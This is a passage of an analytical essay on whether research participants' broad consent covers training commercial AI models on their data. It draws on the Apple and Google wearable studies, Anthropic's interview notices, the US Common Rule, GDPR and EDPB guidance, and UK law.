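# Consent when research participants' data later trains commercial AI

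## How study data reaches a commercial model, and what participants are told

Informed consent means telling people what a study involves and letting them decide whether to take part. Many consent forms also let the organisation behind the research reuse the data later for purposes described only by type, such as "research" or "product improvement". Ethicists call this broad consent, as opposed to study-specific consent, which covers a single described study or use.

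Broad consent developed for stored tissue samples and medical records, well before companies were selling large AI models. Some of the data these companies use comes from studies. Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of examples, which can include participants' answers or recorded heartbeats. People disagree about whether someone who once agreed to "research" has thereby agreed to this use of their data.

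### One record, from the wrist to the model

Apple sponsored the Apple Heart and Movement Study and ran it with the American Heart Association and Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Researchers have trained several models on its data and published accounts of the work, so a reader can follow one participant's record most of the way to a commercial model. The participant below is imaginary, but the steps come from what the organisers and researchers have written.

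A woman in the United States with an iPhone and an Apple Watch reads on the American Heart Association's web page *Apple Heart and Movement Study* that the study explores the link between physical activity and heart health. The *Apple Heart and Movement Study FAQs* add that the research can lead to "new interventions and products". She installs Apple's Research app, selects the study, signs the consent form on the screen and chooses which types of data to share. Her watch and phone then supply sensor readings, and she fills in surveys.

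A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, had reviewed the study before she saw it. The board belonged to Advarra, a company that reviews other organisations' research.

Under the privacy policy for Apple's health study apps (Apple, 2020), a random code replaces a participant's contact details before her data reach Apple's systems. Her record is then de-identified, meaning that it no longer carries her name or other listed identifiers. It is also coded, because a key still connects the code to her. European law would call it pseudonymised. Apple's policy allows other members of the study team, such as the principal investigator, to keep data in identifiable form. If everyone who held the key destroyed it, the record would become unlinked, and its holder could no longer use the code to look her up. It still might not be anonymous, which is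 a stricter standard requiring that nobody could trace the data to her by any reasonably likely means. Re-identification means working out whose record a de-identified record is.

So far the data have served the study she joined. The next step is secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Exactly where that begins is debatable here, since a study of "heart health" can cover many purposes, but the published models give an idea of the range of uses.

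*RelCon* (2024) describes training a motion model on data from 87,376 participants. The data came from watch accelerometers, which recorded movement along three axes 100 times a second. The researchers cut the recordings into pieces of 2.56 seconds. A neural network turned each piece into a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding, and learned to give similar movements similar lists. Training took 24 hours on eight graphics processors and processed about a billion pieces, equal to roughly 30,000 days of recording, so a full day from one participant would be about one part in 30,000. Training left the participants' records in place and produced a network with 3.9 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A company can copy these parameters into a phone, a watch or a larger system without copying any participant's record.

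A model like this is called a foundation model. Developers train it once on a lot of data and then adapt it to many tasks, including ones nobody had in mind at the start. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) describes another, built on behavioural measurements from the same study, which by then had more than 278,000 participants and up to five years of data on each. A more striking reuse appears in *Wrist Photoplethysmography Predicts Dietary Information* (2025). Photoplethysmography measures the pulse by shining light into the skin. The researchers matched pulse signals from the wrist with descriptions of meals and found that the signals carried some information about what people had recently eaten. Participants who signed up for a study of exercise and the heart might be surprised that their pulse data could be used this way.

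All of these are research models. The papers show that a company's study supplied training data for foundation models, which is a substantial step toward a product, but publishing a model does not mean it is used in a watch on sale to the public.

### Three routes

When a company runs its own study, as Apple did here, the same company designs the study, holds the coded data and makes the product. The consent form for an earlier project, the Apple Heart Study, told participants about the link to a product. Comstock, in *Heart Study app could be Apple's first FDA-cleared product*, quoted a section of the form headed "Commercial Gain", which said that the study was "part of the development of a new investigational device" and that Apple would use some of the data in a submission to the US Food and Drug Administration. The form also warned participants not to expect a share of any profits. It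 documents the use of study data to develop a product, but these lines describe a device and a regulatory filing and don't mention training a model.

Google recruits in a similar way, through an app called Google Health Studies. In *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026), 4,418 people in the United States consented by electronic signature, and the analysis included the 841 with complete data. They wore Fitbit devices or Pixel Watches, and the researchers processed the readings with a wearable foundation model before combining them with clinical measurements. Study records can help a company this way even if they aren't used to train the foundation model, because the researchers fit a smaller model to its output. Advarra's board approved this study too.

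Data can also start at a hospital or university and pass to a company. This route can overlap with company-run research, as the Heart and Movement Study had a hospital on its team, and Apple's policy lets members of a study team share data with one another. The transfer may happen under a contract. Anthropic's *Model training notice*, which explains how the company trains its Claude AI models, lists datasets obtained "through agreements with third party organizations" among its sources, without naming the organisations or their fields.

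A transfer may also happen almost by accident, as when a university researcher uploads an interview recording to an online transcription service whose terms allow it to train on customers' files. The University of Kentucky's sample consent language on AI includes a sentence for this case, which says that the participant's data may be "stored, retained, and used for training" by the maker of the software, according to the software's terms. Researchers can choose other sentences for software that runs on local machines and shares nothing, or for AI tools inside the university's own secure environment. The template is evidence that the university foresees such transfers and tells researchers to disclose them. Because it offers several options, it doesn't show how many studies, at Kentucky or elsewhere, pass data on in this way.

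Publication is the most open route. In December 2025, Anthropic released transcripts of interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI (*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, 2025). The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work, and they had consented both to analysis for research and to public release. Anyone who downloads a public transcript can train a model on it, including companies the participant has never heard of. Companies do look for such material. Anthropic's training notice lists openly available datasets among its sources, and nothing suggests that Anthropic is unusual in this.

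Study data can also be published with more restrictions. *OpenMHC* (2026) is a dataset from My Heart Counts, a Stanford University study that ran through a phone app. Every user must register individually and may not pass the data on. Users may train generative AI models on it only if nobody can extract or recreate the data from the resulting models, and they may use the data only for research outside clinical care. It is not clear how anyone would verify the condition on generative models.

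My Heart Counts also lets participants choose which measurements to share, for example step count but not heart rate. This partly resembles tiered consent, in which a person accepts some kinds of reuse and refuses others. But this choice, like the choice of data types in Apple's study, covers only which data leave the phone, not how they are used afterwards.

### What the notices tell participants

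Anthropic Interviewer is a tool that Claude uses to interview people, usually for ten to fifteen minutes. After testing it with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic used a pop-up to invite ordinary Claude users to be interviewed about their hopes and fears for AI during a week in December 2025. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that nearly 81,000 people from 159 countries took part. Anthropic has continued to run interviews since then and has changed the notice that accompanies them. The table compares the notice for the December sessions with the one for sessions after 23 March 2026.

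| | December 2025 | After 23 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Anthropic conducts research and publishes the results | Anthropic may publish summaries, and also de-identified responses in line with choices the participant makes during the session |
| Improvement | "improve our models and services" | "research and improvements" |
| Storage | Up to five years | No period in the notice |
| Sharing | Staff with a need to know have access | Staff with a need to know have access; Anthropic may also share data with outside researchers or journalists, subject to the session choices |
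| Account data | Anthropic anonymises any analysis that draws on identifiable account information | Anthropic may combine answers with aggregated summaries of the person's Claude use, and may compare one person's answers across studies |

The newer notice is better in some respects. It gives participants choices about publication and is more explicit about outsiders and links to account data. But it is vaguer about model training. The December notice told participants that the interview might improve Anthropic's models, whereas the newer one refers to "research and improvements". Participants have to guess what is to be improved or follow a link to the supplemental privacy policy for interviews, where Anthropic writes of "product and model improvement".

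That second document also contains a table of legal bases, the grounds on which an organisation may use personal data under laws such as the GDPR (the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation). One row covers improving the services and conducting research "excluding model training", and the next covers the same activities "including model training". Both rows contain the same justification, word for word, and list the same three grounds: consent where Anthropic asked for it when collecting the data, scientific research, and legitimate interests. An organisation that relies on legitimate interests does not need to ask permission, but it must be able to show that the person's interests do not outweigh its own.

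The table has separate rows for research with and without training, but Anthropic claims for training every ground that it claims for research without training. Consent is only one of those grounds, and it is listed as applying only where Anthropic has asked for it. A participant who clicked "agree" therefore cannot tell from the table whether her agreement is what permits the training, or whether Anthropic would consider itself entitled to go ahead without it.

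Claude users can opt out of having Anthropic train on their ordinary conversations, but that setting probably did not cover the December interviews. Anthropic treated those interviews as feedback, the same category as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ConductAtlas's comparison of the January and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's privacy policy shows that, under both, Anthropic continues to use material people have reported through its feedback mechanisms, even if they have opted out of training. On a natural reading, this includes interviews with people who had already opted out. Participants do have some protection, because Anthropic separates feedback from user IDs before training on it, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, a trade-press account of the July revision.

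The five-year limit in the December notice matches Anthropic's general rule for feedback, which *Updates to our Privacy Policy* dates to September 2025. For retention of data from later sessions, the supplemental policy refers readers to the main privacy policy. Anthropic added a description of study data to the main policy only in July 2026, according to the same log of updates.

The interviews appear to be coded data, not unlinked and certainly not anonymous. Two versions of Anthropic's notice provide for analysis of responses together with account information, which would be impossible if nobody could match the two. The December version describes responses as "de-identified from your user ID" when staff review them, and the other uses "de-linked" instead. Either term might lead a reader to think the connection to her account is gone, but both apply only to the stage when staff read the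 interview.

Researchers have good reasons to keep participants' answers linked to their usage data. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that wellbeing was more closely related to how people approached AI than to how much they used it. This finding required both kinds of data. But the link also makes the data traceable to a person.

The phrase "improve our models" is also ambiguous. The team behind the interviews, in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, describes turning its findings into "changes to Claude's behavior, new evaluations, and product improvements". This could mean that people read the results and decide what to change. Training a model on the transcripts themselves is different, and matters more to the participant because the model then learns from her own words. The notices allow both. They show what Anthropic reserves the right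 to do, but not whether any interview has been used to train a model.

Anthropic's help pages also list a separate notice for sessions completed after 29 September 2026. Someone interviewed in December, April and October would have three notices to consult, and would need to remember the interview dates to know which notice applied to each.

Apple's policy for study apps has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't mention model training. It allows Apple to use coded data "to develop health-related products and improvement activities", and also for other research studies if the consent form for the particular study permits it. This wording makes clear to participants that their data may be used for products, but it covers product development with or without training a model. The policy dates from November 2020, three years before the appearance of *Large-scale Training of Foundation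 Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023), which thanks the study's participants. Each study's own consent form contains fuller terms and prevails over the policy wherever they conflict.

*Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* reports that the language of the Heart and Movement Study's consent form prevented the researchers from sharing the sensor data with other scientists. This restriction is easy to defend as a privacy protection, but it also means that outside scientists cannot check the model by retraining it from the same recordings, while researchers inside the study can keep using them to build new models.

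The University of Kentucky's sample language is much more direct than either company's. It includes a sentence telling participants that the researchers will use their data "to train and refine our artificial intelligence (AI) models", with a blank for the purpose. Other sentences cover the risk that AI systems can detect patterns that in rare cases make re-identification possible, and explain that the resulting systems may have commercial applications and that participants will receive no money from them. Kentucky advises researchers to adapt the sentences and avoid generic language about AI, so actual forms may be better or worse than the template. Still, the template shows that one ordinary sentence is enough to tell people their data will train a model, so a company that writes "improvements" instead has chosen the less informative word.

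### What the wording leaves open

A participant who has read all of this carefully would still not know which product she was helping to make. "Health-related products" could mean a warning about an irregular heartbeat or an estimate of her diet, and she might welcome only the first. With a general-purpose model, there is hardly a specific product to name, because the same model is used for conversation, coding and business analysis, and its developer does not know in advance what customers will do with it.

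A participant also would not know which company will end up with her data. She signs a form thinking of one sponsor, but Apple's policy allows it to transfer all the personal information it has collected in a merger, reorganisation or sale. Anthropic's training notice has a similar provision that also covers bankruptcy. Even when she signs, she may not know who makes the transcription software or who will download public datasets containing her data.

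Even when a notice gives a time limit, it is uncertain how long the data will affect models in use. The five-year limit applies to storing an interview, so a model trained on it in the fourth year may stay in use long after the fifth. For training data in general, Anthropic decides how long to keep it based partly on how long the models trained on it stay in service, and may reuse it to train newer versions.

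Participants can withdraw from an Apple study in the Research app, but Apple warns that deleting the app only pauses data collection. After a withdrawal, Apple stops receiving new data, but its policy allows it to keep and continue using what it already has. In Kentucky's sample sentence, once the data have been used in training, "it may not be possible to withdraw or remove it". When a user deletes an ordinary Anthropic chat, the company removes it from its back-end within 30 days, according to PPC Land. But one December interview participant wrote in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, that the conversation was not saved in the chat history, which leaves nothing there to delete. For interviews, the supplemental policy instead gives an email address for requests.

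People disagree about whether these gaps make the original agreement worthless. Some think broad consent is enough if the form accurately describes the type of use and the organisation protects the data. Others think training a commercial model is so different from what participants expect when they agree to research that it needs separate consent. Still others think the signature matters less than people suppose, and that participants' protection comes from competent, independent oversight of what happens to the data afterwards.

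## The view that broad consent is enough

Defenders of broad consent accept that participants cannot foresee every use of their data. They hold that an adult can still knowingly agree to unforeseen uses if she understands what kind they will be and who will check them. Similarly, someone who leaves money to a cancer charity doesn't choose which laboratories will receive it, but few would call the gift uninformed. She relies on the charity's stated purpose and on trustees who have to keep to it.

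Cancer Research UK's *Data science* (2026), an article by the charity's data liaison manager Leslie Glass and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to medical data. Researchers who recruit patients to test one hypothesis may later find that a new sequencing method or a better algorithm lets them use the same records to answer a question they never thought of, but they need "permission to look again". Glass adds that many cancer patients take part because they want to help others with the same diagnosis, and that broad consent lets researchers act on that wish. On this account, a researcher who leaves old data unused is letting participants down. The charity has an interest in broad consent because it funds research that benefits from reuse, and so do patients who want their data to stay useful.

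Asking again also costs money and loses data. Researchers have to trace participants, some of whom have moved or died, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. If a tenth of the participants behind the *RelCon* motion model had ignored a new request, the researchers would have lost data from more than 8,700 people.

The cost of asking participants again is a weaker argument for broad consent than it used to be. In *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025) propose that researchers should have access to participants' future health records only for a set period, such as five years, before having to ask again. They argue that electronic contact makes this feasible, and that researchers who cannot find a participant would keep the samples and records they already have and lose access only to newer records.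 Apple could reach its participants through the study app on their phones far more cheaply than a biobank could trace someone who gave blood in the 1990s. Cost is still a good reason for broad consent in old tissue collections, but a much weaker one in studies run through an app.

Defenders also say that participants agree to safeguards as much as to a range of uses. Grady and colleagues (2015), reporting on a workshop of bioethicists in *Broad Consent for Research with Biological Samples*, proposed getting broad consent at the start, overseeing later projects and, where feasible, keeping donors informed. These conditions distinguish broad consent from blanket consent, which places no limits on later use. In *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples*, a study in Malawi and South Africa, participants preferred broad to study-specific consent. The study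 lists review of any future research by an independent ethics committee as one condition of broad consent.

In the United States, the realistic alternative to broad consent is often no consent. An IRB can waive consent for low-risk research that would otherwise be impracticable. Fisher and Layman (2018) observe in *Genomics, Big Data, and Broad Consent* that broad consent is more transparent than a waiver and gives participants more opportunity to decide. A participant can refuse to sign a consent form but may never hear about a waiver. Broad consent is therefore better than what many participants would otherwise get, but this doesn't show that it is enough.

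### Naming the companies

Broad consent is harder to defend when the use is commercial, because a patient who wants to help other patients may not have a company's profits in mind. Cancer Research UK recommends that consent forms state explicitly from the start who may use the data, "including commercial organisations", why they may use it, and that nobody will ever share direct identifiers.

In April 2026 the charity changed its policy to require researchers it funds to state in their consent clauses that they may share samples and data with organisations inside and outside the UK, including commercial ones, to support other health-related research. It developed the wording with research nurses, trial managers, patient representatives and the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England. It is piloting the clause in one group of clinical awards this year and strongly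 encourages it for all other grants.

A participant who signs this clause knows that companies may receive her data, which the word "research" alone would not make clear. She can also rely on the clause's limit to health-related research. The clause does not mention training AI models, though Glass's article lists AI among the reasons for pooling data on a large scale.

Even when a consent form is candid, the consent can go out of date. Rothstein and colleagues imagine a healthy 25-year-old who gives a blood sample and lets researchers follow her health records indefinitely. Years later the records mention a mental illness or domestic violence. She might now say no, but she has probably forgotten that she agreed, so any right to withdraw is of little use to her. The consent form of UK Biobank, a large British store of samples and health data, grants access to medical records "even after my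 incapacity or death".

Some organisers already set time limits. *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use* describes a rheumatology clinic that offered a broad consent form to 390 consecutive outpatients between July 2023 and May 2024. 292 patients returned it signed, and one later withdrew. The consent ran for five years, although patients also agreed to the use of their data beyond that period, for 30 years. The figures show that patients who receive such a form in a clinic will often sign it, but they are weaker evidence of deliberate choice, because hardly anyone asked about the content.

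### What the American form must say

The Common Rule governs research that US federal agencies conduct or support, so many company studies fall outside it. Its last revision added a form of broad consent, in section 46.116(d) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). This consent covers only storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable data and biospecimens (samples such as blood or tissue) for research.

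*Understanding Broad Consent* (Maloy and Bass, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who runs a drug trial for prostate cancer. He needs study-specific consent for the trial, because broad consent never covers the study a person is joining. He can also ask each patient for broad consent to store extra tissue. He can later run genetic tests on that tissue without further consent, as long as the earlier form was broad enough to include them.

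The form must tell the participant:

- the foreseeable risks and benefits, how far the researchers will keep her records confidential, and that she can refuse or stop without penalty;
- what types of research may follow, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit them;
- which data or samples researchers may use, whether they may share them, and what types of institutions or researchers may work with them;
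- how long storage and use may last, which can be indefinitely;
- that nobody will inform her of the details of specific studies, if that is the plan, and that she might have refused some of them;
- that she may not receive results relevant to her own health, unless the researchers know they will always disclose them;
- whom to contact with questions or after a research-related harm.

An IRB may not drop or alter any of these elements. The admission that the participant might have refused some of the studies is unusually frank. It comes close to stating the defenders' position on the form, that she is agreeing without knowing everything and has been told so.

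The regulation requires less disclosure about money. Where appropriate, the form must include a statement that biospecimens may be used for commercial profit and whether the participant will share in it. The Code of Federal Regulations contains no matching requirement for data. A form for heart recordings has to describe the types of institutions that may do research with them, so it should disclose that these include companies, but the participant would have to infer that the companies hope to make money.

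Once a participant has given broad consent, later research needs less review. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) describes two partial exemptions, one for storing her material and one for research on it. An IRB checks that each later study falls within the scope of her consent and adequately protects privacy and confidentiality, but it does not carry out a full review, and the researchers do not need new consent.

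If a participant refuses broad consent, no IRB may later waive consent for storing her identifiable data or using it in secondary research. Without this rule, researchers could obtain permission from an IRB after she had refused.

But the protection covers only identifiable data. Under the Common Rule, data are identifiable only if the researcher can readily ascertain whose they are. According to Rothstein and colleagues, American researchers may de-identify health records and samples and then use them without notice, consent or outside oversight. The Common Rule would therefore allow a participant's de-identified record to be used to train a model even if she had refused broad consent. An ordinary study consent form must at least state whether researchers might remove identifiers and reuse the data in future studies without asking again. That statement may be all a participant reads about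 reuse if her institution never offers broad consent.

### Why few institutions adopted it

US regulators first proposed broad consent as the only route to secondary research with biospecimens, identifiable or not, according to *Implementing Regulatory Broad Consent Under the Revised Common Rule* (2019). Researchers and patients objected that this would hold back medical advances, and the final rule made it one option among several. The article predicted that institutions were unlikely to use broad consent.

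There seems to be no national count of institutions that use broad consent, but some universities have explained why they don't. University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* says that its IRB does not plan to offer it, with possible limited exceptions, because investigators would need "a sophisticated tracking system" and can already obtain study-specific consent, ask for a waiver or remove identifiers. University of Rochester's *Exempt Status Determination* (2024) cites the lack of federal guidance as a reason for not using the two exemptions.

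Institutions have to track refusals because a refusal limits an IRB's power to waive consent later. If a patient refuses broad consent in the cardiology department, an IRB considering whether to waive consent for a neurologist's study five years later needs to know. The *Summary of Changes to the Common Rule* from COGR, an association of research universities, notes that many institutions with sample collections already used several broad consent forms from different departments. An institution that never offers the official form has no such refusals to track, so the rule gives institutions a reason not to offer it.

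Federal officials did little to make broad consent easier to use. They had proposed publishing standard forms with the rule, but according to an advisory committee document from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2017), they left institutions to write their own and expected to issue guidance later. Seven years later, Rochester was still citing the lack of guidance. The scope of the form also confuses experts. The guide by Maloy and Bass says that a doctor cannot use broad consent for blood left over from a routine examination, but the regulation expressly includes material collected for purposes other than research.

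Interest in the general idea of broad consent was wider than interest in the official form. Chandler, Brady and colleagues (2019), in *Broad-scale informed consent*, surveyed 61 federally funded medical research centres in autumn 2017, before the new rule applied. They asked about any institutional policy for agreeing in advance to future contact, use of samples or sharing of clinical data. Thirty-seven centres reported policy work on at least one of these, and the barriers they mentioned most often were technical systems and the effect on clinical work. Their answers suggest that hospitals were not opposed to broad consent in principle. But hospitals can avoid the official form by removing names, so it can do little to protect the participants whose data they pass on.

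### Consent to an area of research in Europe and Britain

The GDPR normally requires consent to be specific. However, Recital 33, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, allows people to consent to certain areas of scientific research when researchers cannot yet fully identify their purposes, in keeping with recognised ethical standards.

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) explain how far this latitude extends. The Board, an independent EU body that promotes consistent application of the GDPR, adopted the guidelines as a draft on 15 April 2026. The public consultation ended on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026). The Board does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

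Under the draft, an organisation cannot merely tell people that it will use their data for scientific research. It should name a field, such as oncology, or an expected outcome, such as better treatments from genetic research. Before each new project, it should consider whether the project fits within that area and whether participants would reasonably expect it. If the project falls outside that area, the organisation should ask participants about it separately. This separate request is dynamic consent, which can therefore be used alongside broad consent.

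The European Data Protection Board expects more safeguards when consent covers a vaguer purpose. The organisation should publish details of each project as the research progresses and give people a way to receive updates, such as a newsletter. It should also consider an expiry date for the consent, an independent trustee to control access, or an oversight body that could include a representative of the participants. In one of the Board's examples, a network of university hospitals collects treatment data for five years under broad consent covering specified medical disciplines. An independent ethics committee approves each project. If the network adds a discipline, it asks patients for consent again. After five years, it needs new consent to include data from later treatment.

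Removing names is less likely to exempt data from these rules than from US rules, because the GDPR generally still treats coded data as personal data for anyone who holds the key linking the codes to people.

The United Kingdom has moved broad consent from a recital into binding law. Section 68 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows consent to an area of scientific research if the organisation cannot fully identify the purposes of the research when it asks. The organisation must follow recognised ethical standards and, as far as the research allows, let people consent to only part of it. Section 67 defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not. A company may find this definition easier to satisfy than the European draft, though courts and regulators will have to decide what is reasonable.

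### One clause and three uses

Suppose a participant in a study of heart health signs a clause permitting "research and product improvement". On its own, the clause would not meet the standard in the European draft, because "research" names no field. Even if the rest of the form limits the research to heart health, recital 33 does not cover "product improvement", because it relaxes the GDPR's requirement of specific consent only for science. The company would have to meet that requirement to rely on the phrase, and the participant can't tell from the phrase which product she would be improving or how.

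Much therefore depends on whether a use counts as scientific research. The European Data Protection Board lists six factors for deciding this. If a project meets all six, the organisation may presume that it qualifies. Otherwise the organisation has to show why the project should count, and its case gets stronger with each factor the project meets. The table applies the factors to a typical version of each of three uses. The results are judgements, not rulings by the Board, and a company could organise its work differently.

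| Factor | Published study | Diagnostic model for sale | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical approach | A research plan with a hypothesis or stated objective | A plan for development and testing, but perhaps none for later updates | Systematic engineering, aimed mostly at performance |
| Ethical standards | An ethics committee reviews the study | A committee probably reviews the clinical testing | A committee is unlikely to review the training |
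| Results open to checking | Other scientists can criticise the methods and data | The company may publish test results and protect its trade secrets | The company may publish scores, but outsiders can check little of the training |
| Independence | Qualified researchers choose the question and can publish the answer | Depends on whether they could publish a disappointing result | Researchers may be well qualified, but the business sets the goal |
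| Aim | Knowledge, possibly along with profit | Better diagnosis and profit | Mainly a better product |
| Contribution to knowledge | Yes, if the question has merit | Yes, if the method is new or has a new use | Possible, often as a by-product |

The published study qualifies easily, even if a company's own employees carry it out. But a study can be good science and still fall outside the consent participants gave. The researchers who found dietary information in pulse signals from Apple's study might meet all six factors. If European law had governed their work, they would still have had to consider whether someone who joined a study of movement and the heart would expect an analysis of her meals, and they should have asked her permission if she would not.

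For the diagnostic model, the answer changes over the product's life. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a pharmaceutical company testing a new drug for a rare disease. The trial counts as scientific research, even though the company intends to make money, because qualified researchers follow a plan reviewed by an ethics committee and publish the results. A company that develops a model to detect irregular heartbeats and tests it in the same way has a good claim to be doing research on heart health.

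Once the model is on sale, the company may keep retraining it on the participants' recordings, perhaps to suit a new watch or reduce complaints about false alarms. Engineers may do this without a research question, an ethics review or any plan to publish. The work then looks like ordinary product development, and consent to research no longer covers it. The draft requires organisations that use research data for another purpose to test whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It also requires a new consent or another legal basis for further research that goes beyond an earlier consent, and it would be odd to require less for a commercial update.

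Broad consent to research on heart health does not cover even the training of a general chatbot. One of the Board's examples of scientific research involves a company that develops generative AI, but the research is a study of bias in such models. The company carries out the study with a university, submits it to an ethics board and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. It may then use the results commercially. Training a chatbot for sale has few of these features. Even if a company showed that the training was itself scientific research, it would be research on AI, and the participant agreed to research on heart health.

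The defenders' own wording supports a similar conclusion. Cancer Research UK's clause would allow a company to receive data to develop a diagnostic model, because that is health-related research, but not to develop a chatbot that writes emails and computer code. The strongest case for broad consent therefore supports a form that names companies and limits the field of research. It gives much less support to a phrase like "research and product improvement", which does neither.

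In the United States, the official form of broad consent likewise covers only secondary research, but going beyond it has fewer consequences because the Common Rule does not regulate product development that isn't research. The Congressional Research Service has asked policymakers whether the rule protects people well enough when researchers use identifiable data to develop AI applications, and whether it should apply to such work at all.

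In Europe, a company that wants to use data in ways participants didn't consent to may look for another legal basis. Anthropic's policy for interviews, for example, lists legitimate interests alongside consent. For heart recordings and other health data, the GDPR also requires that one of a short list of exceptions apply. A company that wanted to train a commercial chatbot on such data would probably have to go back to participants and ask for their explicit consent.

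## The view that AI training needs its own consent

Even on a generous reading, broad consent to heart research does not cover training the general chatbot. Some critics would require separate permission to train the diagnostic model too, although it belongs to the field of research that the participant agreed to.

Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026), in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, make a case of this kind about transcripts from online therapy. They point out that a therapist who records a session to train human therapists needs a separate consent form, and that the patient can withdraw permission at any time. Digital platforms often record every session and train models on the recordings under terms of service that few users read. Larrauri and colleagues want regulators, insurers and health systems to require a separate opt-in for training.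 They are writing about patients, who are often in distress when they sign up, and they treat this as a reason for stricter rules than other sectors might need. For participants in a study, who have at least signed a research consent form, the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. A person's consent covers a use only if she had the information that mattered to her decision.
2. Training a commercial model differs from an ordinary later study in its purpose, scale, permanence and profits, and these differences matter to the decision.
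3. A clause that mentions only "research" or "product improvement" does not tell her about them.
4. Such a clause therefore does not authorise the training.

### What matters to the decision

Defenders of broad consent can accept that people need to know what matters. The Common Rule similarly requires that participants receive "the information that a reasonable person would want to have", and the Code of Federal Regulations bars an IRB from dropping this requirement when it approves an altered consent procedure. But a reasonable person doesn't want to know everything. Someone joining a heart study would hardly ask which statistical software the researchers use, and a defender could say that training a neural network is just another method of analysis.

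The evidence is mixed on whether AI training needs its own consent. Siviglia (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subject Research*, reports the view of a committee advising the US health department that participants might not authorise later uses of their data if they knew everything about those uses. This view is a judgement rather than a measurement. By contrast, *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* found support for using large de-identified datasets to train models that predict strokes. Participants accepted an opt-out system, in which researchers may use the data unless the person objects. But they set conditions, including transparency and clear health benefits, and most of them had been affected by a stroke or mini-stroke or knew someone who had. Their conditions suggest that they cared more about what the model was for than about whether it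 involved AI.

### How far training differs from older uses

The change of purpose is clearest in models that learn from brain data. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained on brain scans and on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, usually through sensors on the scalp. Older models learned from labelled examples. For a seizure detector, experts marked each stretch of a recording as "seizure" or "non-seizure", so the dataset was useful mainly for detecting seizures. Foundation models don't need such labels. Developers hide a short piece of a recording and have the model predict it from what comes before and after. After tens of thousands of these predictions, the model has learned general patterns in brain signals, not just the signs of a seizure.

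Hanley and colleagues regard the old need for labels as a kind of structural protection because it kept later uses close to what participants might have expected. In their example of what could happen without it, a participant agrees to let researchers use her EEG recording for future research, and a university team trains a diagnostic model on it and publishes the model. A surveillance company then downloads the model and adapts it to track employees' stress and attention. Neither the participant nor the university team could reasonably have foreseen this adaptation, but it is technically straightforward.

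Older commercial research could also take unexpected directions. In 1951, researchers obtained cells from Henrietta Lacks without her consent. These HeLa cells could reproduce indefinitely, and scientists used them in ways nobody had anticipated. Larrauri and colleagues compare them to patient data inside AI systems. Still, a drug company that studies tissue is usually looking for a treatment, whereas a general model of brain signals could serve a hospital, an advertiser or an employer. This contrast depends on the type of model. A detector for irregular heartbeats has about as definite a purpose as a heart drug, so purpose gives little reason to require separate consent for the detector but not the drug.

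Scale is a weaker reason for separate consent. According to Hanley and colleagues, a traditional epilepsy detector might be trained on about 80 hours of EEG, while a foundation model called BrainWave was trained on more than 40,000. But a participant has no obvious reason to object to a larger dataset, in which her own share is smaller. A better reason to worry is that developers combine datasets. The University of Kentucky offers researchers a sentence warning participants that combining datasets may make re-identification more likely. Drug researchers also combine datasets, so the warning would be useful in their consent forms too.

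Drug research can be permanent in much the same way as AI training. A participant who leaves a drug trial can't erase what the company learned from her or take the drug off the market. If a company can't remove her data's influence from a trained model, she should be told before she agrees, but she has an equally good claim to be told that she can't undo her contribution to a drug.

Profit from patients' biological material also predates AI. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a court denied a patient property rights in his tissue, although it had commercial value. Hanley and colleagues argue that such rulings don't settle whether people who provide brain data have a moral claim to some return. They are wary of paying individuals, because this might pressure marginalised people to sell data they would rather keep private. They prefer returns to the communities and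 institutions that contributed the data, such as academic access to the model or lower prices in poorer settings.

Healthcare Law Insights, a law-firm blog, gives an example in which AI use and commercial drug development overlap. A research institution feeds 15 years of patients' genetic data into an AI model to look for drug targets. Its lawyers then ask whether the old consent forms authorised AI analysis, sharing across datasets or commercial drug development, and the blog answers "almost always no". If so, the forms were as inadequate for drug development as for AI. However, the blog overstates the Common Rule by treating specific consent as a general requirement, when the rule expressly allows broad consent.

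Anyone who demands separate consent for AI training because the use of the data is permanent or profitable should also demand it for drug development, and some critics would. The argument for requiring separate consent only for AI is strongest for general-purpose models, because their uses are still undecided when training begins.

### Profit from blood and profit from data

A disclosure about profit from data is missing from ordinary study consent as well as from the official US form of broad consent. In *The Human Subjects Research Regulations and Data Sharing*, Spector-Bagdady notes that the duty to mention commercial profit in ordinary consent covers participants' samples but not their data.

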